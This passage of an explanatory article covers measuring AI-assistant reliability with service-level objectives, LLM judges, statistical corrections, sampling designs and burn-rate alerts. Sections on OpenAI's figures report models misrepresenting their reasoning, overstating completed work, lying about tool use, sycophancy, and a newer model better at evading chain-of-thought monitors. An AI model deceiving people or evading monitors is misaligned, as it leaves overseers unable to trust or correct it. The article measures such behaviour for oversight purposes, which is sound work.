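With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the estimate of specificity was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

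### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference starts with the error rate that people find and uses the judge to sharpen it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version called PPI++:

estimate = rate found by people + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the responses people labelled)

Suppose people label 2,000 responses chosen at random from the 56,000 and find 24 errors, or 1.2%. The judge flagged 1.5% of those responses but only 1.3% of the full sample. The labelled responses therefore apparently include slightly more bad ones than usual, so the estimate should come down. The weight λ sets the size of this correction, and the operator chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. At λ = 0 the judge has no influence. For a judge with the error rates above, the best value is about 0.6, which gives an estimate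 of 1.08%.

With human labels alone, the estimate would be uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points either way, and adding the judge reduces this to about 0.3. To reach the same precision without the judge, people would have to label nearly twice as many responses. The judge adds almost no precision when failures are very rare. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the judge has a specificity of 0.999, nearly all of its flags are false, and using them reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 6%.

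Prediction-powered inference requires human labels on a random sample of outputs from the model being measured, so every new model needs fresh labels. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, the operator can in principle measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for later models. This requires less labelling, but the operator has to assume that the judge detects each new model's errors as reliably as it detected the first model's.

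### Failures too rare to count

If the assistant is at the limit of its harm objective, about six of the 56,000 responses judged in four weeks are harmful. A judge with a specificity of 0.999 flags about 56 good responses by mistake. If its sensitivity is 0.80, it also flags four or five of the harmful ones. More than nine in ten of its roughly 60 flags are therefore wrong. If the assistant became twice as harmful, the number of flags would rise to about 65, which is a smaller change than the seven or eight flags by which the count commonly varies by chance.

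People can deal with the false flags by reading all 60 flagged responses, which is only about two a day. The harmful responses that the judge missed are harder to find, because they are scattered among nearly 56,000 unflagged ones. Suppose people read 1,000 of the unflagged responses and find nothing harmful. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding nothing in n responses would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a value close to 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on the rate when a sample contains no failures. For 1,000 responses the bound is 0.3%, which across all the assistant's traffic would allow up to 3,000 missed harmful outputs, 30 times the budget of 100.

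The operator therefore has to measure the judge's sensitivity on harmful examples from elsewhere, such as past incidents and testers' attacks, and then assume that the judge does as well on kinds of harm nobody has thought of. The rule of three also has to account for sensitivity when the judge checks the responses. If the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, zero flags in n responses gives an upper bound of 3.75 ÷ n on the rate of harmful outputs, instead of 3 ÷ n.

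Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of the rule to work out how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without their audit of about 700,000 responses finding it. The plain rule would give about 0.0004%. But they assumed the audit would reliably find only behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These assumptions raised their threshold to 0.00286%, or about 20 expected appearances in the audit.

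Stratified sampling can also make the estimate more precise. The operator divides traffic into groups, samples them at different rates, and weights the results to match each group's true size. Suppose a filter that takes little compute marks 10,000 of the 1,000,000 answers as risky, and these contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The operator judges all 10,000 and uses the other 46,000 labels on a random sample of the remaining 990,000 answers. With a perfect judge, the estimate of 100 harmful answers would be uncertain by about 40 either way. That uncertainty comes entirely from the harmful answers the filter did not mark. With a simple random sample of 56,000 answers, the uncertainty would be more than 80 either way.

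Importance sampling does the same thing without fixed groups. The operator sets each response's chance of selection by how risky it looks, then weights each selected response by one divided by that chance. A response with a 50% chance counts as two, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. A single harmful response that looked safe can therefore use up the whole harm budget in the estimated total, so the operator should set a minimum chance of selection. With either design, the operator has to check the judge's error rates separately in risky and ordinary traffic, because a judge may raise many more false flags among borderline conversations.

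### What one judge missed

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares a language-model judge with thorough human review in checking an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of conversations, reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated checks had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the company's pass-or-fail release gate flagged none of them. By the rule of three, the gate probably catches fewer than 13% of such defects.

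The judge was best at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It rarely caught faults that depended on earlier turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered. However, the zero came mostly from the software around the judge. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about 125 suspected bugs, and 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had no category for these, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

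No formula could have corrected the gate's figure. If the flagged rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. When a low-sensitivity judge does flag something, the correction can be large. Zhang and colleagues give an illustration in which sensitivity is about 0.2 and 10% of conversations are flagged. The implied defect rate is 29% to 56%, depending on the specificity, which they had not measured. Their conversations came from a generator that favoured difficult, multi-step orders, so the exact rates probably would not hold for ordinary customers.

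The study also tested its human reviewers. Two reviewers independently labelled 80 conversations and agreed on 72 of them, but one found 15 defects and the other nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Human labels are the standard for measuring a judge, so defects that both the reviewers and the judge miss will make the judge's sensitivity look better than it is.

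### OpenAI's deception rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. A monitor read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, in a large set of conversations representative of real traffic. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84%.

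A quick correction is to multiply the flagged rate by precision, to remove false flags, and divide by recall, to add back missed cases. This gives about 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking (2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84) and about 4.6% for o3. The false flags and missed cases almost cancel, so the published figures seem nearly right.

But the same monitor will have higher precision on a dataset where deception is more common, because there are fewer honest responses to flag by mistake. OpenAI did not publish the mix of deceptive and honest conversations in its dataset or the monitor's specificity. The table shows the specificity that each possible mix would imply and the result of applying the Rogan-Gladen correction.

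| Deceptive share of the test dataset | Implied specificity | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking | Corrected rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.996 | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 0.990 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 9% | 0.981 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.803 | below zero | below zero |

If half of the dataset was deceptive, which would be a natural design, the monitor must have raised false flags far less often on real traffic than on the dataset. The true rate for gpt-5-thinking could plausibly be 2% or well under 1%. The comparison between the models is more reliable, because o3's rate is more than twice that of gpt-5-thinking in every usable row, although this assumes that the monitor works equally well on both models.

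The human labels used to correct a judge's count may be less accurate than the judge. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same system card, puts the share of responses with at least one major false claim at 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. When people checked the judge's verdicts on individual claims, they agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. If so, a specificity calculated from those human labels would be too low, and the correction would remove real errors from the count.

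In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI forecast that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. This percentage already has the form of an SLI. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 violations per 100,000 in live traffic, or 99.9366% of outputs without a violation. The forecast would have met an objective of 99.95%, but the live result would have missed it.

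Williams and colleagues measured categories of deception separately in GPT-5.4's live traffic. Per 100,000 responses, the model misrepresented how much work it had completed 259.1 times and lied about its use of tools 206.8 times. Adding six similar categories, such as invented facts and hidden uncertainty, brings the total to at most 1.1% of responses. These figures don't show that deception has halved since GPT-5, because both the categories and the judges are different. They are also the judges' raw counts, so they include any false flags. Even a specificity of 0.9995 would produce about 50 false flags per 100,000 responses, which is most of the harassment figure.

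### When the measurement goes wrong

A judge from the same family as the model may share its blind spots. If both learned the same wrong date from the same web pages, the judge will pass the error. OpenAI gave its factuality judge access to the web, which should help catch such errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same vendor as one of the four models under test. A judge's verdicts can also influence the people who check it. In the same study, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people's labels towards it.

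Blind spots are most harmful when a new model makes subtler errors than the one before, because the indicator can improve while the assistant gets worse. Suppose the invented assistant's true error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.5%, but the judge now catches only 40% of its errors instead of 80%. The flagged rate falls from 1.3% to 1.1%. An operator that still corrects for the old sensitivity will report an error rate of about 0.7%, down from 1.0%.

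A version of this problem already affects monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning, was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. A recall of 84%, measured in 2025, is therefore a poor basis for correcting these models' rates.

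Changes to the judge can produce a false alarm instead. If an update lowers the judge's specificity from 0.995 to 0.99 and the operator keeps using the old value, the assistant's reported error rate jumps from 1.0% to 1.6%. The operator should record which model, prompt and scoring form produced each label and, as with a changed definition, compare the old and new versions on the same responses. Similarly, when its graders changed, OpenAI recomputed GPT-5's results on the hard cases to make them comparable with those in the GPT-5.4 card.

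Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, but they are not a random sample. Users can report only the errors they notice, and they tend to miss confident false answers, which makes those answers dangerous. If the operator makes the feedback button more prominent, complaints will rise even if the answers don't change. Users may also reward sycophancy, where a model flatters them or agrees too readily. OpenAI instead measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses, and found it 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. User reports are more useful as a source of hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on how the model performs in cases where users flagged hallucinations.

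Privacy limits what anyone can sample. The figures from Williams and colleagues cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, business customers, outside developers' software and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. Someone who asks about an illness or a crime might well choose a temporary chat. If the invented assistant had a 1% error rate in the 60% of traffic that its operator could examine and 2% in the rest, the true rate would be 1.4%, but even a very large sample of the examinable traffic would give an estimate of about 1%. An operator can use a model to assess private conversations and report only totals, but people still need to read some of those conversations to measure the model's error rate.

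Outsiders have even less to work with. Williams and colleagues tried replacing OpenAI's traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat differed from the live rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. OpenAI later announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that four outside organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would independently assess its models and monitoring systems.

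A measurement system can also stop working without anyone noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which something in the software behind a personal-assistant agent failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The system had 4,286 tests and 827 further checks. Sixty-seven of those checks passed for months without running anything because their code was in a field with the wrong name. In another incident, a summary counted checks that failed but skipped checks that crashed, and reported that everything was in order. A judge can fail in the same way if it times out on long conversations and the operator's software counts a missing label as good. The indicator will then improve for the conversations in which the assistant is most likely to misbehave.

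A person reading the agent's output as a user would caught about 70% of Wu's silent failures. Wu also had a language model review the previous day's output. It found real faults but had two bugs, one of which made it falsely report that a text had been cut short. A review of the first 15 incidents found that the checks already in place would have fully prevented none of them, while checks added afterwards at least partly blocked 13 from happening again. The evidence comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, and it leaves out any failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. An AI system also helped write both the incident reports and the paper.

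Wu found the 67 empty checks by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to catch and seeing the check still pass. An operator can test a judge in the same way by adding 20 responses with known errors to its queue each day and leaving them out of the indicator. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 should flag about 16 of them. If it flags none, the operator learns within a day that the judge has stopped working.

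## Choosing the target and the time window

The invented assistant's objectives, 99% of answers free of factual errors and 99.99% free of harm, have no stated justification. A real operator could base the numbers on current performance, what users tolerate, the error rate of whatever the assistant replaces, the consequences of a failure, or a contractual or legal duty.

### Where the number comes from

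Current performance is the easiest basis for a target because the operator already has the data. In Google's mobile game example, 97.123% of requests succeeded over four weeks, so the proposed objective was 97%. Thurgood (2018) documented the game's objectives in *Example SLO Document*, acknowledged that nobody had yet checked them against users' experience, and scheduled a review for about a year later. The team can meet a target like this from the first day and will notice if the service gets worse, but the target can't show whether the service was good enough to begin with. O'Reilly also warns that a team may commit itself to heroic efforts to maintain whatever level its system has reached.

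Thurgood rounded availability down to the nearest 1%, which is risky when failures are rare. If 98.9% of an assistant's answers contain no factual errors, rounding down to 98% nearly doubles the number of answers that may contain one. If 99.99% of its outputs are harmless, rounding down to 99% permits a hundred times as many harmful outputs.

In principle, users' tolerance is a better guide. Google recommends setting the objective at the level above which almost all users are happy, and suggests comparing failures with support tickets. It also describes experiments in which engineers make a service slightly worse and see whether customers leave. Such experiments can mislead even when they only slow pages down, because unhappy customers may stay only until a competitor appears. Tolerance of false answers is even harder to measure, because people can't object to errors they haven't noticed.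 In its decision table, Google recommends loosening an objective that a service misses while customers remain satisfied. For an assistant that invents convincing references, this rule would allow more invented references. Deliberately serving extra false answers would also harm the people in the experiment. The operator could instead show users real answers with the errors marked, and ask which answers they would have accepted.

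Comparing an assistant with the person or tool it replaces has the advantage of measuring whether users are better off. If a help desk gives wrong answers to 3% of questions, an assistant that errs on 2% looks like an improvement, and waiting for 99.9% accuracy would leave people with the worse service. But the comparison is only fair if both answer the same questions and are graded by the same judge. Scale also matters, because a help desk that answers 20,000 questions a month makes 600 errors at 3%, while an assistant that answers 1,000,000 makes 20,000 at 2%. Whether that is worse depends on what people would have done about the extra 980,000 questions without the assistant. A model may also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas staff make different mistakes from one another.

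Knowing what a failure costs helps the operator decide when to stop improving. If each factual error costs $2 in refunds and support calls, moving from 99% to 99.5% prevents 5,000 errors every four weeks and is worth up to $10,000. Google finds this calculation easiest for advertising, where a failed request directly loses revenue. With an assistant, much of the harm falls on users and doesn't appear in the operator's accounts. The average can also mislead, since 10,000 errors that cost $2 on average could be 9,999 harmless ones and one that costs $20,000. Google contrasts a contacts application that fails to show some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. It would shut down the whole service to fix the second fault. The cost calculation doesn't settle whether an operator may permit any failures that serious.

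The main advantage of a target set by contract or law is that the team can't relax it. But a team that meets its contract may see no reason to do better, and a duty to take reasonable care doesn't translate into a percentage. O'Reilly recommends caution about what to promise, because a promise to many customers is hard to change.

These methods work better together than alone. A duty sets the minimum, the cost of failure and the available alternatives indicate what is acceptable, and current performance shows what is feasible. If the acceptable level is out of reach, Google suggests an "aspirational" objective, which the team tracks but doesn't have to act on when the service misses it. That is reasonable for a slow page, but if a model can't reach the acceptable level on questions about medicine doses, the operator should probably stop it from answering them until it improves. O'Reilly prefers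 to start with a loose target and tighten it, and the software company Honeycomb began at 75% for an AI feature.

O'Reilly's *Choosing Good Service Level Objectives* repeats the advice not to do much better than the objective, but this advice works poorly for AI models. An assistant that is almost always right encourages people to stop checking its answers, but its operator can hardly schedule false answers the way Google scheduled outages for Chubby.

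### A baseline that moves

If the target is defined relative to the model already in use, the error rate can grow with each release. Suppose a new version can launch if its error rate is at most 10% higher than the old one's. Over a year, twelve monthly releases could each meet this rule and together multiply the error rate by 1.1¹², or about 3.1, raising it from 1.0% of answers to 3.1%.

Each step is also hard to detect. The first release raises the error rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, but even with a perfect judge and 56,000 labelled responses per version, the difference is uncertain by about 0.12 percentage points either way. Jouneaux and Cabot's format for AI service agreements includes a drift metric that subtracts the previous window's average from the current one. This metric would reveal a sudden drop, but a limit on it would never flag a sufficiently slow decline.

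A fixed objective prevents this, provided nobody resets it every quarter from the latest measurements. The operator can also keep an old version as a permanent reference and run it on the same recent requests as each new candidate. When the operator changes the objective, it should record the old number and the reason, so that later readers can see how far the target has moved.

### Rolling and calendar windows

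A calendar window covers a fixed month or quarter and then resets, while a rolling window always covers the most recent period, such as the last 28 days. Suppose a bad release uses up the whole budget for factual errors between 24 and 30 June. With calendar months, the team has a full budget again on 1 July. With a 28-day rolling window, 24 June doesn't drop out until 22 July.

Google regards rolling windows as closer to users' experience, because users don't forget a failure when the month ends. It recommends rolling windows of a whole number of weeks, so that every window contains the same number of weekends. Calendar windows fit business planning better, but in the middle of a quarter nobody knows how large the error budget will be, because it depends on how many requests are still to come. They also give a team with budget left near the end of a quarter a reason to take risks, because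 unused budget doesn't carry over.

A rolling window has its own weakness for AI models, because it mixes results from different versions. If the old model erred in 0.5% of its answers and the new one errs in 2%, the four-week error rate is only about 0.9% a week after the launch, and it doesn't cross the 1% limit until the tenth day. The operator should therefore also report each version's error rate since its launch.

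### The shortest useful window

A short window lets a team react sooner, but it has to contain enough judged failures for the team to distinguish a real change from chance. The count of failures in a random sample typically varies by about its square root. If the team expects 20 failures, any count from 11 to 29 is within about twice that variation and could easily be due to chance.

Let m be the number of failures expected in the window when the service is exactly at its limit. If the failure rate doubles, the expected number becomes 2m. An operator might accept a false alarm in 5% of windows and want to catch a doubling in 90% of them. To limit false alarms, it has to set the alarm level at or above m + 1.64√m. To catch enough doublings, the level can't be higher than 2m − 1.28√(2m). Both conditions can hold only if:

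m ≥ (1.64 + 1.28√2)² ≈ 12

So the window has to be long enough for about a dozen expected failures:

shortest window in days = 12 ÷ (judged events per day × permitted failure rate)

At its limit, the assistant should make 20 factual errors in the 2,000 responses judged each day. Detecting a doubling of the error rate requires a window with about 12 expected errors, so the shortest window is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6 days. A doubling raises the expected daily count to 40, and an operator that reacts to 29 or more errors would catch about 97% of doublings within a day. These figures assume a perfect judge. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995, the shortest window is about 1.1 days. Smaller changes take longer to detect, since a 50% rise requires about 41 expected errors instead of 12.

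For harmful outputs, the same formula gives 12 ÷ 0.2, or 60 days. Over four weeks, a doubling raises the expected count only from about 6 to 11. An operator that reacts only to counts of 11 or more would miss 44% of doublings. If it reacts to 6 or more, it catches nearly all of them but raises a false alarm in about half of the windows in which the assistant is exactly at its limit.

The factual objective could therefore use a window of a week, which evens out differences between weekdays and weekends, or the usual four weeks. The harm objective needs either a quarterly window or about 4,300 judged responses a day. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) also recommends quarterly budgets for mature services with objectives above 99.99%, because the permitted downtime is so small. But a quarter is a long time to leave a doubling of harmful outputs unnoticed,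 so the operator shouldn't rely on the window alone to detect one.

Strict targets are practical only with enough tests to measure them. Thurgood's game has a correctness objective of 99.99999%, and its engineers can measure it because a program injects about 200 tests with known answers every second. Over four weeks, that is roughly 484 million tests, with a budget of 48 errors. At 2,000 judged responses a day, the assistant's operator would need about 164 years to expect a dozen failures at the failure rate this objective allows.

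### Groups hidden in the total

Suppose 5% of the assistant's traffic, or 50,000 answers every four weeks, is in one minority language. The assistant errs in 8% of those answers and in 0.6% of the rest.

| | Answers | Factual errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority language | 50,000 | 4,000 | 8% |
| All other traffic | 950,000 | 5,700 | 0.6% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,700 | 0.97% |

The assistant meets its 99% objective, although speakers of the minority language receive false answers 13 times as often as everyone else. Their failure rate could reach 20% without breaching the objective if the other languages had no failures. This limit is the permitted failure rate (1%) divided by the group's share of traffic (5%). A new model could also leave the total failure rate unchanged while cutting errors in the other languages from 0.6% to 0.5% and raising them in the minority language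 from 8% to 9.9%.

Separate objectives would expose the problem. Google sets different availability targets for different classes of request or customer; in its example, the target is 99.9% for free users and 99.99% for premium ones. For an assistant, it makes more sense to divide traffic by topic or language, because an operator that applied Google's tiers to factual errors would knowingly allow free users ten times as many false answers as premium users. Dividing by topic can also save money, since the operator could send medical questions through slower, more expensive checks without running them on every request.

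A separate objective for the minority language requires many more labels. A random sample of 2,000 responses a day contains only about 100 in that language. At a 1% limit, the operator would wait 12 days for a dozen expected failures, compared with 0.6 days for the whole sample. If all traffic were split into 20 groups this size, detecting a doubled failure rate within a day in every group would take 24,000 labels a day, or two thirds of all responses. A separate harm objective would be almost meaningless because it would permit only five harmful outputs in four weeks. Even if the operator judged every response in the language, it would wait 67 days for a dozen expected harmful outputs. The judge may also make more mistakes in some languages than in others, so people would have to check its labels in each one.

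More objectives also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of appearing to miss its target by luck, at least one will do so in 64% of windows. Google sees the same effect with individual customers, because a customer who sends few requests has either perfect availability or, after a single failure, very poor availability. Google still finds it useful to track problems that affect many customers at once.

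A looser minimum for every group is a compromise that takes less data to check. The operator could keep the overall objective at 99% and require at least 95% for every language. If the minority language had an 8% error rate, the breach would be clear after about 600 judged responses, which the ordinary sample provides in six days.

### Chains of steps

The more steps an agent's task has, the stricter the target for each step must be. If a task has 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and failures are independent and never corrected, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 99% of tasks to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or fail about once in 2,000 attempts.

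Correcting errors greatly improves the task's success rate. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, each step effectively succeeds 99.5% of the time and the task succeeds about 90% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, the task succeeds 98% of the time.

Dependence between steps can also raise the success rate. In an extreme case, the agent misunderstands one task in 100 so badly that it fails at every step, and completes the other 99 perfectly. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task. The 82% figure is therefore a rough guide, which is another reason to count whole tasks. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that multiplying the availability of components is likely to give only a rough order of magnitude.

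Backups and checks work less well when they tend to fail together. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, but if they miss the same errors, they would still miss 10%. In Google's example, a service that is available 99.9% of the time in one location would in theory be available 99.9999% of the time if it ran in two, but only if the locations failed independently, which is "almost never the case". Treynor and colleagues add that two different systems close together may be safer than two copies of the same system far apart. By the same reasoning, a second model from another developer may be a better checker than another copy of the first.

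Treynor and colleagues divide a service's error budget among its critical dependencies, the components whose failure makes the whole service fail. If the service uses half its budget on its own faults and has five to ten such dependencies, each can fail only a tenth to a twentieth as often as the service itself. Google's rule of thumb is therefore that a dependency needs one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. They count each dependency once, however many times it appears, because a single outage affects every use of it at the same time. An outage of the model behind an agent can also be counted once, but factual errors have to be counted across all 20 calls because the model can make a new one on each call.

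### Models bought from another company

Many companies build products on a model that another company runs. Under the rule of the extra nine, a product with an objective of 99% of answers free of factual errors would need a model that achieves 99.9%. If no supplier offers one, the company can give the model reliable documents to work from, check its answers or restrict its topics. It can also publish a lower target, which Treynor and colleagues think is often the correct choice.

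Suppliers' standard contracts offer little help. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late 2026, the company supplies outputs "as is" and gives no warranty that they are accurate. The customer must decide whether outputs suit its purpose and warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. With some exceptions, the terms limit each side's liability to the fees of the previous 12 months.

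OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 likewise does not guarantee accurate content. The closest it comes to a promise about quality is a warranty that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. Unless the documentation specifies an error rate, a customer would struggle to make a claim under that warranty if false answers became more common. A newer edition took effect in January 2026, and in July ConductAtlas, which monitors such documents, recorded the accuracy disclaimer in OpenAI's terms.

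OpenAI's *API Scale Tier* offers large customers an SLA of 99.9% uptime, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists SLAs for uptime and latency. A model could meet all of these SLAs while giving false answers all month.

Companies can pass the disclaimer on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat Anthropic's warning about factual claims. A company that instead promises its customers a certain accuracy carries the risk itself, since it probably can't recover the cost from its supplier.

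Changes to the model also affect the buyer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement promises notice only when an update materially reduces what the services can do, in which case the customer may end the contract. An update that made the model more likely to refuse a nurse's question might not qualify. Scale Tier gives access to one fixed version of a model, called a snapshot, which reduces the risk of unexpected changes. *Azure OpenAI SLA and Support*, a guide by the consultancy Redress Compliance, reports that Microsoft's SLA for OpenAI models covers neither a fall in model quality nor a model's retirement. The guide recommends fixing the version and testing any replacement before switching.

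A company can also send the model the same test prompts every day. If the model normally fails 1% of them, it takes about 1,200 prompts to detect a doubling of the failure rate in one day. If the prompts are harder and the model normally fails 20% of them, about 60 are enough. The harder set can show that something has changed, but it can't replace a sample of live traffic.

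## Detecting when the budget is being spent too fast

If the invented assistant's operator checks the error budget only once every four weeks, a release that uses up the budget in the first week can keep giving false answers for three more weeks. An alert has to reach someone while most of the budget is left, but not so often that engineers learn to ignore it. For conventional services, engineers base these alerts on the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the failure rate the objective permits. With a 99% objective, an assistant that errs in 4% of its answers has a burn rate of 4.

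### From a share of the budget to a threshold

A burn rate of 1 uses up exactly the whole budget by the end of the window, and a higher rate uses it proportionally faster:

share of budget used = burn rate × time elapsed ÷ objective window

An operator can decide how much budget it is willing to lose before someone reacts, then rearrange the formula to get the threshold:

threshold = share of budget × objective window ÷ alert window

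Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends starting with three alerts for a 30-day objective. The two faster alerts page an engineer, day or night, and the slowest files a ticket for the next working day.

| Budget used | Alert window | Calculation | Burn-rate threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 | 14.4 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 | 6 | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 0.10 × 30 ÷ 3 | 1 | Ticket |

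The assistant's four-week window would give 13.4, 5.6 and 0.93, which is close enough to use Google's figures here.

Simpler alert rules work badly. An alert that fires whenever the failure rate over the last ten minutes exceeds the permitted rate could fire 144 times a day for a service that still meets its 99.9% objective. A 36-hour window avoids this, but the alert then keeps firing for 36 hours after engineers have repaired a total outage. A single burn-rate threshold can also miss rapid spending. With a threshold of 36 over one hour, a service could run at a burn rate of 35 and exhaust its budget in 20.5 hours without triggering an alert.

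Google also pairs each long window with a short one, about a twelfth as long. The 14.4 alert goes off only if the burn rate is above 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The long window shows that the service has used enough of its error budget to matter, and the short window shows that it is still failing. In Google's example, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The alert starts about five minutes into the fault and stops five minutes after it ends. With only the one-hour window, the alert would continue for most of another hour.

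Server failures are easy to catch this way. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on 16 June, and the company posted a public notice at 17:29. Against a 99.9% objective, a 10% failure rate is a burn rate of 100, which would trigger Google's one-hour alert within nine minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes a second outage, in which the company posted a notice seven minutes after it began.

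### What breaks when the failures are answers

A loose objective limits how high the burn rate can go. If every event fails, the burn rate is 1 ÷ (1 − SLO), which is 1,000 for an objective of 99.9% but only 4 for the 75% that Honeycomb started with. At 75%, neither paging alert can go off. Google gives the same warning about a 90% objective, where a total outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour. The alert with a threshold of 14.4 can go off only if the objective is above about 93%, and the alert with a threshold of 6 only if it is above about 83%.

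Models also rarely fail completely. At a 99% objective, the paging alerts correspond to error rates of 14.4% and 6%, so the bad release in the running example, at 4%, would use up the whole budget without paging anyone. The three-day alert would catch it, but its threshold of 1 suits a service that usually runs far below its permitted failure rate and has occasional outages, whereas a model makes errors steadily. If the assistant's normal error rate is 0.95%, the three-day rate in its sample will exceed 1% by chance about a third of the time.

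Lowering the one-hour threshold to 4 would make it unreliable because the hourly sample is too small. The judge labels 2,000 responses a day, or about 83 an hour, and at the permitted rate these contain an average of 0.83 factual errors. Four errors in an hour would exceed the new threshold. That happens by chance about seven times in four weeks when the assistant is exactly at its limit, and it happens in only 43% of hours during the bad release.

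The five-minute window is worse, because it contains only about seven judged responses. At least two must be wrong for the burn rate to exceed 14.4. If the assistant's true error rate jumped to 20%, fewer than half of the five-minute windows would contain two or more errors, so this check, which is meant to cancel stale alerts, would often cancel alerts about a real, ongoing problem.

For harmful outputs, the sample causes false alarms instead. One harmful output among an hour's 83 responses is a rate of 1.2%, which is 120 times the objective's limit and triggers all three alerts. The alerts would therefore page an engineer five or six times in four weeks for an assistant exactly at its limit, and the judge's false flags would add about two pages a day unless a person checked them first. Google describes the same problem in a service that receives ten requests an hour, where a single failure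 uses 13.9% of the 30-day error budget for a 99.9% objective. In the assistant's sample, each harmful output represents about 18 in the full traffic, or 18% of its budget.

Judging also takes time, while a server reports its own errors immediately. If the bad release goes out at six on a Friday evening and the people who confirm the judge's flags return at ten on Monday morning, the assistant uses 38% of its error budget in those 64 hours. Late labels also make the short window misleading, because it describes the service as it was when those responses were written. If the judge takes longest over long conversations, the newest figures will come mostly from short, easy ones. The operator should date each error by when the user received the response, and wait until nearly all of a period's labels are in before calculating its burn rate.

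### Longer windows and running totals

The simplest fix is to replace the one-hour window with a 24-hour one. In a day's sample, the operator expects 20 factual errors at the permitted rate. If it sets the alarm at 35 errors and checks once a day, chance alone will trigger the alarm about once in two years, assuming a perfect judge. The alarm would still catch about 80% of doublings in the error rate on the first full day. The bad release would produce 80 errors a day, so if the operator updated the 24-hour count every hour, the count would pass 35 about six hours after the launch, when the release had used less than 4% of the budget. Hourly updates would cause a few more false alarms.

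A daily alarm is poor at detecting slow drift. An assistant can get worse without a new release, because its users start asking harder questions or the facts it learned go out of date. If its error rate gradually rises from 1.0% to 1.25%, the expected number of errors per day goes from 20 to 25, and the alarm, set at 35 errors, takes about a month on average to go off.

A sequential test adds up the evidence from many days. In the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, the operator keeps a running total:

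new total = old total + today's errors − reference value

Each day, the operator adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts a reference value, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. The reference value lies between the acceptable daily count and the count the operator wants to detect, so 22.5 is a sensible choice for a rise from 20 to 25. Four days with 24, 19, 27 and 28 errors would give totals of 1.5, 0, 4.5 and 10. At the permitted rate of 20 errors a day, the total keeps returning to zero, but at 25 it climbs by 2.5 a day on average. With an alarm at 30, the operator would learn of the rise after about 12 days and have fewer than one false alarm in two years.

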